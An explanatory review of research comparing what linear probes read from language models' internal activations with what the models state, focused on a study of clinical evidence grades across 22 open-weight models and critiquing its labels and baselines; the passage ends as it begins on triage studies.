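# What language models represent internally and what they state when asked, in medicine and other high-stakes uses

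## What does it mean for a model to represent something it does not state?

Suppose a doctor asks a language model to grade the evidence for a treatment supported by a single small trial, and the model answers "high". A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity while the model processes the claim that the treatment works, and ranks that claim as weak.

The case is an illustration of a pattern that Tayebi Arasteh (2026) measured across 22 models in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. The study found that such a classifier partly recovers how well research supports a clinical claim, while the grades the models write are close to uninformative.

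Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them to answer medical questions and summarize clinical research, where readers need to know both what a study found and how far to trust it. A model's answer can be wrong about how far to trust the study even when an outside method can recover better information from the computation that produced the answer. Researchers describe this as a gap between what a model represents and what it states. Here, a model represents a property if someone can read that property off the model's internal numbers, which does not imply awareness or intent.

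### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a sentence, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. Partway through the stack, the list at the last word of a claim reflects the whole claim. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models that each have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, or about 131,000 numbers per token in total.

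After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the process again. The reader sees only the chosen tokens. The model computes thousands of numbers to produce each one, and some of the information in those numbers may never affect which token is chosen.

### How a probe reads activations

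A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the activations the text produces. The model itself stays unchanged. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one token, the usual (logistic) probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With a toy activation of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.6, 0.4, −1) and *b* = 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.4 and *p* is about 0.60. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers.

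To find the weights, a researcher needs items with known labels, such as claims that experts have graded. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for items that have the property and low for the rest. A probe with thousands of weights can do this partly by memorising quirks of its training items, so only its performance on items it has never seen counts as evidence. Tayebi Arasteh fitted a four-grade version of the probe to the activations at the last token of each of 14,425 claims, chose the best layer using a second set of 3,093, and reported results on a further 3,093. Azaria and Mitchell set a harder test by holding out whole topics, so a classifier trained on statements about cities, companies and animals had to judge statements about chemical elements.

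### Ranking well: AUROC

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The researchers gave each of six candidate answers three scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked whether the answer was correct, and the output of a linear probe.

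| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight correct-incorrect pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, so its AUROC is 1.0. The probability of "True" ranks Volvo Buses above three wrong answers and level with BMW Group, and ranks Volvo above two. Counting the tie as half gives 5.5 out of 8, or 0.69. Gekhman and colleagues count a tie as a miss, so they get 5/8. The probability of writing the answer ranks only three of the eight pairs correctly, because the model overwhelmingly favours "BMW".

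The probe ranks both correct answers above the four incorrect ones, but its scores are far too low to be read as probabilities. The highest is only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones.

### Meaning what the number says: calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to separate right from wrong or strong from weak, regardless of the scores' absolute values. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual outcomes. The standard example in medicine is a risk score. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* explains that if the score predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, 30% of them should go on to have the event.

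Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating 95% confidence in five of its answers and 85% in the other five. Four of the 95% answers are right, but only one of the 85% answers is. Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80, which is respectable. The calibration is very poor, because the 95% answers were right 80% of the time and the 85% answers only 20% of the time. The stated confidence is off by an average of (15 + 65)/2 = 40 percentage points. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use the same kind of average, over ten groups of predictions, and call it the expected calibration error.

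If every 95% were changed to 80% and every 85% to 20%, the calibration would be perfect, but the AUROC would still be 0.80 because the order of the answers would stay the same. Writing 50% beside all ten answers would also be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix, given enough answers with known outcomes to rescale the scores against. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because no rescaling can separate answers that received the same score. Which one matters more depends on the use. A reviewer with time to check twenty claims out of a hundred needs a good ranking, while a clinician deciding whether a 10% risk justifies an operation needs the 10% to be accurate. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* notes, for appendicitis in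 children, that a badly calibrated model can do harm even when its discrimination looks excellent.

### Five places to look, and who can look there

A model's developer can read its activations. So can anyone with suitable hardware if the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are public. Customers who use a closed model through a website or programming interface ordinarily cannot read them, which is why Tayebi Arasteh lists closed models as untested.

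A model also computes token probabilities as it produces each word. Developers and users of open-weight models can see these probabilities, but customers of a closed model can see them only if the provider shares them. One can read the probability of the answer itself, or ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Neither measures only whether the answer is true. Azaria and Mitchell point out that the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so a false but ordinary sentence can score higher than a true but unusual one.

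Anyone who can ask a model the same question many times can check whether its answers agree, without access to the model's internals. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the answers can differ between runs, and wide disagreement is a warning that the answer may be wrong. However, a model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time, and this method would miss that error. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, treat such consistent errors as a separate type from errors that turn up occasionally among many different answers.

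Anyone can read the model's stated answer. That answer includes any grade the model gives when asked, such as the "high" in the opening example.

The last of these is stated confidence, a phrase such as "probably" or a number such as "90% sure". It is also visible to everyone, and it is easy to confuse with a token probability. A model writes "90%" as it writes any other text, by choosing likely tokens. Nothing in that process requires the number to match a probability of 0.9 anywhere in the computation.

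More people can read what a model writes than can inspect its activations. Outside researchers can compare the two only on open-weight models, and most people who use a model for medical questions see only the text.

### True, correct and well supported

Studies of internal signals measure at least three different properties, and the literature often runs them together.

Whether a claim is true depends on the world. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's test sentence "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is true regardless of which model processes it.

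Whether a model's own answer is correct depends on the model as well as the question, since two models can answer the same question differently. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right. The probes read the activations after the model had processed the question but before it had written any of the answer, so there was not yet a claim to be true or false. On trivia and other sets of factual questions, the probes predicted correctness better than the confidence that the models stated in advance. Kadavath and colleagues had drawn the same distinction earlier, and cautioned that a classifier of this kind may pick up how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it.

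Evidence strength is how well research supports a claim at a given date. A false claim can have strong support. The World Health Organization advocated locked boxes for storing pesticides in farming areas, where self-poisoning is common. A trial in rural Sri Lanka then compared 27,091 households that received lockable containers with 26,291 that did not. It found 293 poisonings per 100,000 people in the first group and 318 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Tayebi Arasteh's collection of claims records the old belief that locked storage prevents poisonings as false, but with the high evidence grade it appeared to merit before the trial. A true claim can also have weak support, as when a drug works well but only one small study has tested it.

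With a perfect truth detector, a doctor could learn that a drug works but not how much research supports that claim. Most work on internal signals has focused on truth and correctness, so its results do not necessarily apply to the strength of the evidence for a claim.

### How medicine grades evidence

The most familiar scale for evidence strength is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers use it to rate how certain they can be that an estimated effect reflects the true effect, as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the same drug can have high-certainty evidence for lowering blood pressure and low-certainty evidence for preventing strokes.

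Ratings start at high for trials of an intervention and at low for observational studies, according to *Dietary Patterns Associated With Anti-inflammatory Effects*, a review that applies the system. Reviewers then look for five problems: risk of bias in the studies, imprecision, inconsistency between results, indirectness (the studies tested somewhat different patients or treatments) and publication bias. A serious concern in any of them lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Reviewers can raise the rating for good observational studies but rarely do, according to *Obstetric, foetal and neonatal outcomes in adolescent pregnancy in sub-Saharan Africa*.

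The evidence from three hypothetical randomised trials of a migraine drug starts with a rating of high. The rating falls to moderate because the patients could tell whether they were taking the drug, which is a serious risk of bias. It falls again to low for imprecision, because few people took part and the results are compatible with a large benefit or with almost none.

The rating also determines the wording. Under the conventions listed in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it if certainty is low. If certainty is very low, the effects are "very uncertain". The migraine drug has a low rating, so it "may reduce" attacks. Without "may", the sentence would claim high certainty, two levels above what the trials support, even though every number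 in the summary would still be correct.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers began looking for unstated information in language models well before anyone did so with clinical evidence. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. Besides measuring P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, they trained an added classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. After training on trivia, the classifier could also distinguish, to a useful degree, arithmetic and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities on these new tasks were badly calibrated.

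Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, and looked for a probe whose two outputs, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, behave as the probabilities of opposite statements should. The probe minimises

$$(p^{+} + p^{-} - 1)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second prevents the uninformative solution in which both equal one half. The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. The results for one model, UnifiedQA, are more telling. When the researchers placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's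 accuracy changed little, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used labelled true and false sentences to train a small neural network instead of a linear probe. It was roughly 60% to 80% accurate on topics it had not trained on, while prompting a model with a few worked examples reached about 56% at best.

Orgad and colleagues later found that the signal peaks at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer token raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on token probabilities. Their probes did not carry over to tasks that require different skills, which was early evidence against a single internal marker of truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues have since argued in *Do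 LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge.

The most quoted figure comes from Gekhman and colleagues. For each of about 1,700 factual questions, they collected 1,000 answers from a model and calculated the share of correct-incorrect pairs that each scoring method put in the right order, as in the Volvo example. The probe beat every method based on token probabilities for all three models and all four types of question, by an average of 40%. This gap is relative, so if the best outside score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would order 70% correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

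In that study, Gekhman and colleagues compared activations with token probabilities, neither of which an ordinary reader ever sees. They also asked the models to state a score in words, on several scales, but left those scores out of the main comparison because they performed poorly.

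## Do clinical models register how strong the evidence is, and do they say so?

Tayebi Arasteh compared what a probe reads from a model's activations about the strength of clinical evidence with what the model writes when asked about it, a comparison that Gekhman and colleagues had set aside. At least one commercial product already grades clinical evidence for its users. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2026 that OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers clinical questions, had a new feature that rates the evidence behind each answer using a scheme built on GRADE.

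The probe picked the right grade for about 47% of claims, while the models stated the right grade for about 22%. Both figures depend heavily on how the study decided which grade was right.

### Where the grades came from

Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 claims from six public sources without manual curation. Of these, 20,611 are graded high, moderate, low or very low. The other 24,523 come from trial reports and have no grade, but many of them were used in a separate test of truth and falsity.

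Nearly all the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials. Its software, described in *Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020), finds trial reports, extracts a snippet giving the main finding, and estimates the probability that the trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh used the snippets as claims and ranked them by that probability, then graded the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low, so no Trialstreamer claim could be graded high.

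Another 395 claims come from *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), which lists established practices that a randomised trial found no better than an older or lesser standard of care. Tayebi Arasteh graded all 395 high, assuming that each practice had looked well supported before the trial. The last 346 come from two American expert panels. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) gives letter grades to preventive services such as screening tests, and the Community Preventive Services Task Force (CPSTF) judges public health programmes such as asthma lessons in schools.

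| Source of graded claims | Number | Basis of the grade | Possible grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trialstreamer | 19,870 | rank of a computed bias score | moderate, low, very low |
| Overturned practices | 395 | assumption | high |
| CPSTF | 224 | expert panel's finding | high, moderate, low |
| USPSTF | 122 | expert panel's letter grade | all four |

About 96% of the grades come from ranking a computer's estimates against each other, and under 2% come from a panel's judgement of the evidence for that particular claim.

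### How the study compared probes with answers

The 22 models are all open-weight and range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve are general-purpose, six have extra training on medical text, and four have extra training in step-by-step reasoning, mostly by imitating a stronger model. All date from 2025 or earlier.

Tayebi Arasteh tested each model's probe on 3,093 claims, of which 77 were high, 761 moderate, 1,501 low and 754 very low. The probe gives each claim four probabilities, one per grade. To turn them into a single score, number the grades from 1 for very low to 4 for high and take the average, weighted by probability:

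$$s = 4p_{\text{high}} + 3p_{\text{moderate}} + 2p_{\text{low}} + p_{\text{very low}}$$

A claim with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.1, a little above low. The study then used a rank correlation to check whether claims with higher scores also had higher grades. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

Tayebi Arasteh also had each model grade the same 3,093 claims in words, with a fixed instruction to rate the strength of the evidence and reply with exactly one of the four grades. Each model did this once with no examples and once with eight labelled examples, two for each grade. The comparison excluded a model if fewer than half of its replies contained a grade, or if one grade made up more than 80% of them. Without examples, this excluded six of the 22 models.

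### The measured gap

The probe recovered some information about the grade in every model. Its median AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.718, with a range from 0.695 to 0.757. When Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades before training, so that there was nothing to learn, the AUROC fell to roughly chance. The probe's accuracy rose over roughly the first third of a model's layers and then stayed level.

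The stated grades did far worse than the probes. The median model graded 22.2% of claims correctly without examples and 21.8% with eight examples. The rank correlation with the true grade was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, compared with 0.34 for the probes of the same models. For the typical model, only the probe was right on 1,126 claims, and only the stated grade was right on 354.

The probe's lead over the models was most consistent for weak evidence. On low and very low claims, the probe was right about 40 percentage points more often than the models given no examples, and about 33 points more often than the models given eight. On moderate claims, the models without examples beat the probe by 14 points, apparently because many of them answer "moderate" by default, but with eight examples they trailed it by 25. On the 77 high claims, the probe led by about 51 points when the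 models had no examples and trailed by about 20 when they had eight. Most high claims are overturned practices, which have a distinctive format, so a couple of examples may have been enough for the models to recognise them.

### Always answering "low" beats the median probe

The paper compares the probe's accuracy with 25%, the expected score from guessing at random among the four grades. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims are graded low, so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the median probe, which was right 47.0% of the time.

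Only the probes for Qwen3-0.6B (53.7%) and Qwen3-1.7B (51.3%), the two smallest models in the study, beat 48.5% by more than sampling error. Neither model gave a usable grade without examples, so the 25-point gap measured without examples doesn't include them.

The same imbalance makes the models' 22% hard to interpret. Always answering "moderate" would score 24.6% and always answering "high" would score 2.5%, so a model's accuracy depends largely on which grade it gives most often. Without examples, the most accurate model was Meditron-7B, a medical model, at 38.8%. It could have reached that by often answering "low", since no model's rank correlation in that condition was above 0.094. A model that always answered "low" would have beaten the median probe, but the study would have excluded it for giving a single grade too often. Tayebi Arasteh argues that the exclusions make the measured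 gap conservative, if anything, but that holds only if the excluded models did not mostly answer "low".

Rank correlation is a better measure here because a model that rated every Trialstreamer claim exactly one level too high would get none of them right but would still rank them perfectly. The stated grades are close to zero on this measure too, so consistent overrating cannot explain the result. The difference between 0.34 and roughly zero is therefore the strongest evidence for a gap. The imbalance does not inflate AUROC either, because answering "low" every time would score 0.5.

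### The probe had 14,425 examples and the model had eight

The probe learned this study's definition of "low" from 14,425 labelled claims, while a model had at most eight examples to infer it from, and none in one condition.

The study's grades do not follow the usual meaning of the words. Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high. In this study, half of all Trialstreamer claims are graded low by construction, however good the trials are. Even if every trial in the database were flawless, three-quarters of the claims would be graded low or very low. The prompt did not include this information. Tayebi Arasteh tried a fixed cut-off on the bias score as a check on the results, but chose ranking because a fixed cut-off puts almost the whole database into one grade.

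Many claims also contain too little information for anyone to grade them. One of the study's examples, lightly edited from a trial report, is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces," which is graded very low. A reviewer would need to know the number of samples, the method of randomisation and whether anyone was blinded, and the sentence includes none of these. The study had no human participants, so it didn't measure how well clinicians would do on the same task, and they might well be close to chance too.

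The probe can do without that information by learning which topics, journal house styles or phrases tend to go with high or low bias scores. A fairer comparison would train the models to state a grade on the same 14,425 claims, or train a classifier on the probabilities the models assign to the four grade words.

### Word counts do better than activations

Tayebi Arasteh tested whether the probe detected anything beyond vocabulary by comparing it with a text-only baseline. Without using a language model, this classifier counts words and short runs of characters, giving less weight to those that appear in most claims. Its AUROC was 0.789, higher than the probe's on any of the 22 models.

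Adding activations to the word-count score did not help in any model, and it lowered the AUROC by 5.6 points on average. The study also tested how often each score correctly ordered two claims with different grades. Activations did 8 to 9 points worse than word counts, whether the two claims used similar or very different words. The ideal test would use pairs with almost identical wording and different grades, but the collection contains almost none.

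The probe picks up more than a claim's length, its share of hedging words and how common its words are. It beat a classifier that used only those features by 11.3 points. Its AUROC was still about 0.60 within a single source, where differences between sources could not help it.

The combined classifier could have matched the word-count classifier by ignoring the activations, so the 5.6-point drop means that adding them made its predictions worse. This usually happens when a classifier has too many inputs for its training data and fits chance patterns. The drop was smallest, at 2.0 points, for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 numbers per token, and it was 7.2 points for Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120. The test therefore shows that the activations did not help this classifier, but they may still contain information that the word counts lack. One of the paper's significance results also looks odd. After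 removing the part of the probe's score that word counts could explain, a rank correlation of 0.114 with the true grade remained, and the paper reports this as significant in none of the 22 models. With 3,093 claims, a correlation of that size would normally be about six standard errors from zero.

The larger problem is that the "true" grade for 96% of the graded claims comes from another word-count classifier, Trialstreamer's bias score. Marshall and colleagues produced that score with a logistic regression on counts of single words, word pairs and word triples in a trial's title and abstract. Tayebi Arasteh's text-only baseline also classified by word counts, using a snippet from the same report, so it was almost certain to succeed.

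Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the recoverable signal is "largely lexical", meaning that it consists mostly of vocabulary. That is correct for these labels, but a word counter produced them, so a model with an excellent grasp of evidence strength would have had no advantage in predicting them. The study is therefore weak evidence either way about whether models represent evidence strength.

The bias score is a rough guide to actual bias, too. Compared with human reviewers' judgements, it had an AUROC of 0.80, which is respectable for sorting search results, its original purpose. When Marshall and colleagues used it to pick out trials at low risk of bias, it found 46% of them, and only 44% of the trials it picked were in fact low-risk. Bias is also only one of the five problems that GRADE considers.

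### The "high" claims are easy to spot for the wrong reason

About three-quarters of the high claims are overturned practices. For these, the models received summaries with a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for a Trialstreamer claim, rather than short statements of an old belief. The summary on pesticide storage reports that the lockable containers failed and ends with "This is a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning." Of the 20 summaries that Herrera-Perez and colleagues print in their article, 19 contain the words "This is a reversal". The study records these texts as false claims with strong support, although they state that a trial found the practice did not work.

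A probe could recognise such texts almost perfectly without detecting how strong the evidence is. This would inflate the average AUROC, which weights the four grades equally. If the AUROC for the "high" grade were close to 1, an overall average of 0.718 would imply an average of about (4 × 0.718 − 1)/3 = 0.62 for the other three grades. That is close to the 0.60 that Tayebi Arasteh found within a single source.

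Some of these practices also probably never had strong evidence. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or doctors used it outside trials, and they warn that many practices catch on because of non-randomised studies or because they seem biologically plausible. One entry, vitamin A for newborns in Africa, has a high grade in the study. But before the trial that overturned the practice, the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence to make a recommendation.

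### The probe fails on an unfamiliar grading system

A probe that detects evidence strength in general should work on claims from a grading system it wasn't trained on. Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two of three grading systems (Trialstreamer's ranks, CPSTF findings and USPSTF letters) and tested it on the third. The average AUROC was 0.520, which is no better than chance.

This result counts against reusing such a probe, but it is harder to interpret as a test of what the models represent, because the three grading systems measure different things. A USPSTF letter grade combines the panel's certainty with the size of the benefit. The USPSTF gives a D when it has moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. The study labels both D and the grade for insufficient evidence "very low". As a result, 19 of the 68 USPSTF claims labeled very low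 rest on fairly strong evidence against the service, as with screening for genital herpes. A probe that measured evidence strength perfectly would be scored as wrong on those claims.

The systems also differ in size. At most 346 claims remain for training when Trialstreamer is held out, and almost all the training claims come from Trialstreamer when either panel is held out.

Results across medical topics were just as uneven. The probe's AUROC on topics it had not seen ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease, with a median of 0.58. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the highest scores to topics where the grade can be inferred from the source.

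### Larger models gave weaker signals

Larger models tended to represent evidence strength less clearly. In the Qwen3 family, six sizes trained with the same recipe, the AUROC fell from 0.757 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 at 14 billion, then recovered to 0.725 at 32 billion. Across all 22 models, the decline with size was smaller but still statistically significant, although the two 70-billion-parameter models scored above the median, at 0.727 and 0.728. The four reasoning models averaged 2.2 points lower than the others, and medical training made no reliable difference.

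Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to the surface wording, which makes evidence strength easy to read with a linear probe, while larger models and reasoning models reorganise the information in ways that make it harder to read. This is consistent with a signal made mostly of vocabulary. Another possible explanation is that larger models represent each token with more numbers, so their probes have more weights and can more easily overfit the same 14,425 claims. The study penalised large weights equally in every model, which would make overfitting more likely in the wider ones. It also had to compress the six largest models to fit them into memory. Neither explanation implies that larger models understand evidence less well.

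### Is the signal just truth under another name?

Evidence grade and truth are correlated in the full collection, and a direction trained to predict grade also predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.842. To separate the two, Tayebi Arasteh built a balanced set in which true and false claims were equally common within each grade. On this set, the grade direction predicted truth at chance (0.504), and the truth direction had almost no correlation with grade.

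The study also measured the angle between the two directions. A direction here is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations, and the angle θ between a grade direction *g* and a truth direction *t* follows from

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot t}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. The measured cosine was 0.000 on the balanced set and 0.012 (an angle of 89.3°) on the full collection.

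Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of a clean separation, because two directions chosen at random in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. The balanced set included only two grades, low and high, because no others had enough claims. The low claims came almost entirely from a collection of ungraded trial findings, to which Tayebi Arasteh assigned a grade by a rule of thumb. The high claims came from the expert panels and the overturned practices. The probe separated low from high almost perfectly, at 0.999, as we would expect if it were telling the sources apart. So the test shows that the source of a claim is unrelated to its truth, which the design had ensured, and it leaves open whether models represent evidence strength separately from truth.

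The distinction between whether a claim is true and how strongly the evidence supports it is still sound. But the study doesn't include enough strongly supported false claims and weakly supported true ones, written in the same style, to show that models track it.

### Pushing on the signal did not change the answers

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations and observing the output. Tayebi Arasteh added the grade direction to the activations at the last token of a claim, in varying amounts and with both signs, and measured how the model's stated certainty changed. The study repeated this with random directions for comparison.

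Steering along the grade direction had no more consistent effect on stated certainty than steering along a random one. Of the six models, it shifted stated certainty the expected way by more than the random direction did in three, and by less in the other three. Steering is an unreliable method, as the paper notes, and the paper draws no causal conclusion. There is also little reason to expect certainty to depend on a direction that mostly reflects vocabulary.

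### A flag for weak claims

The most practical part of the study is a probe that sorts claims by whether their evidence is weak (rated low or very low) or stronger (rated moderate or high). Its median AUROC was 0.692. Tayebi Arasteh proposes using such a probe as an inexpensive way to flag claims for a clinician to check.

Weak claims make up 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims, so flagging every claim would be right 73% of the time. The median flag was right 70.6% of the time. The flag's precision, the share of flagged claims that are weak, averaged 84% over all possible cut-offs, about 11 points better than picking claims at random. The flag's probabilities are also poor. The paper reports Brier scores between 0.2 and 0.3. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. Giving every claim a 73% chance of being weak would score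 slightly better, at 0.198.

| Measure on the test claims | Probe (median model) | Simple alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy over four grades | 47.0% | 48.5%, always answering "low" |
| AUROC over four grades | 0.718 | 0.789, word counts |
| Accuracy of the weak-claim flag | 70.6% | 72.9%, flagging everything |
| Average precision of the flag | 0.839 | 0.729, flagging at random |
| Brier score of the flag | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.198, the same probability for every claim |

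The flag ranks claims better than chance, which is what a reviewer with limited time needs. However, almost 90% of the stronger claims come from the top quarter of one database, Trialstreamer, as ranked by a computed bias score, so the flag mainly detects whether a trial falls outside that quarter. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that a classifier that reads only the text does about as well.

### What survives

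Tayebi Arasteh anticipates the objection about vocabulary, arguing that the gap requires only a signal that is "recoverable and unspoken", not a deep one. A reader who relies on the stated grade gets nothing useful, while a simple check on the activations or the text would provide some information, regardless of whether it detects vocabulary or understanding.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the result is worthless, and it supports the paper's advice not to trust the grades these models state. It does not support the stronger claim, made elsewhere in the paper, that the models contain the information but leave it out of their answers. The word counter does better without using anything from inside a model. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples beat models given eight at predicting an unusual set of labels, which could happen even if the models had no information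 about evidence strength.

The paper lists several limits. Other prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the gap, so the study does not prove that the models cannot express the grade. Merging several grading systems into one scale required judgement. The study tested no closed models and did not measure clinical decisions or clinicians' trust. Still, the 22 open-weight models, asked in these two ways, stated grades that were unrelated to the study's labels. A trained classifier could partly predict those labels from the activations, and could predict them better from the words.

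Other work suggests that the grades models state are sometimes informative. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested two closed OpenAI models on questions drawn from 8,533 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence. Without seeing the review, GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but stated the right quality of evidence for only 38.8%, choosing among the four GRADE levels and "missing". The smaller GPT-4o-mini stated the right quality for 32.1%. When the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 said so only 37% of the time. The reference grades contain some errors because another model, GPT-4o, extracted them from the reviews' abstracts.

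Results on guidelines from the American Heart Association were more encouraging. The association labels its recommendations A when several randomised trials or meta-analyses support them, and C when they rest on limited data or expert opinion. When asked to rate the quality of evidence from 1 to 5, a model gave the A recommendations about 4.1 to 4.2 on average and the C recommendations 3.6 to 3.8. It put the two groups in the right order, which the open-weight models did not. But half a point is a small gap for such a large difference in evidence, and a reader would learn very little from a single rating of 3.8.

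Models do better when the task has explicit criteria. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026) compared models with human reviewers on RoB 2, a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in a randomised trial. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. On the overall judgement, GPT-5 reached 0.78, while the older GPT-3.5 and o3-mini reached 0.42 to 0.44. Agreement was much lower on some parts of the tool, with a kappa of about 0.3 on one of its five domains. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which models given no examples performed poorly on RoB 2, although models had done well with simpler checklists.

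Almost all of Tayebi Arasteh's grades are also based on risk of bias. GPT-5's agreement with human reviewers suggests that a capable model can give useful ratings of this risk when it has a defined scale to apply. A decisive version of the study would use grades that reviewers assigned to each claim, give the model the same evidence those reviewers saw, and train the probe and the stated answer on the same examples.

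## In which other high-stakes tasks has such a gap been measured?

In at least five other studies from 2026, researchers compared what a classifier can read from a model's activations with what the model outputs. The tasks were medical triage, questions about medical images, endoscopy, finance and forecasting. The labels are mostly easier to defend than the computed grades in Tayebi Arasteh's study, because they came from physicians, reference answers or later events. In all five, the labels marked whether a case was dangerous or an answer was right, not how strong the evidence was.

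Two weaknesses of the evidence-grade study recur in these studies. A classifier can partly guess the labels from surface features, and the probes were trained on many labelled examples while the models were given none. The finance study handles the second problem best, and it also reports one of the smaller gaps.

### Triage: a reported gap of 53 points

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and its most dangerous error is reassuring someone who has an emergency. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short cases, of which three physicians had labelled 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. The hazards included anaphylaxis, drug interactions, suicide risk and privacy problems. The researchers prompted each model to help a care coordinator by assessing whether a message contained a hazard and what to do about it.

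Software searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as detected if any appeared. By that count, Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. It also raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. Basu and colleagues then trained a linear probe at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the physicians' label from the activations, averaged over all input tokens. On cases left out of training, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982.

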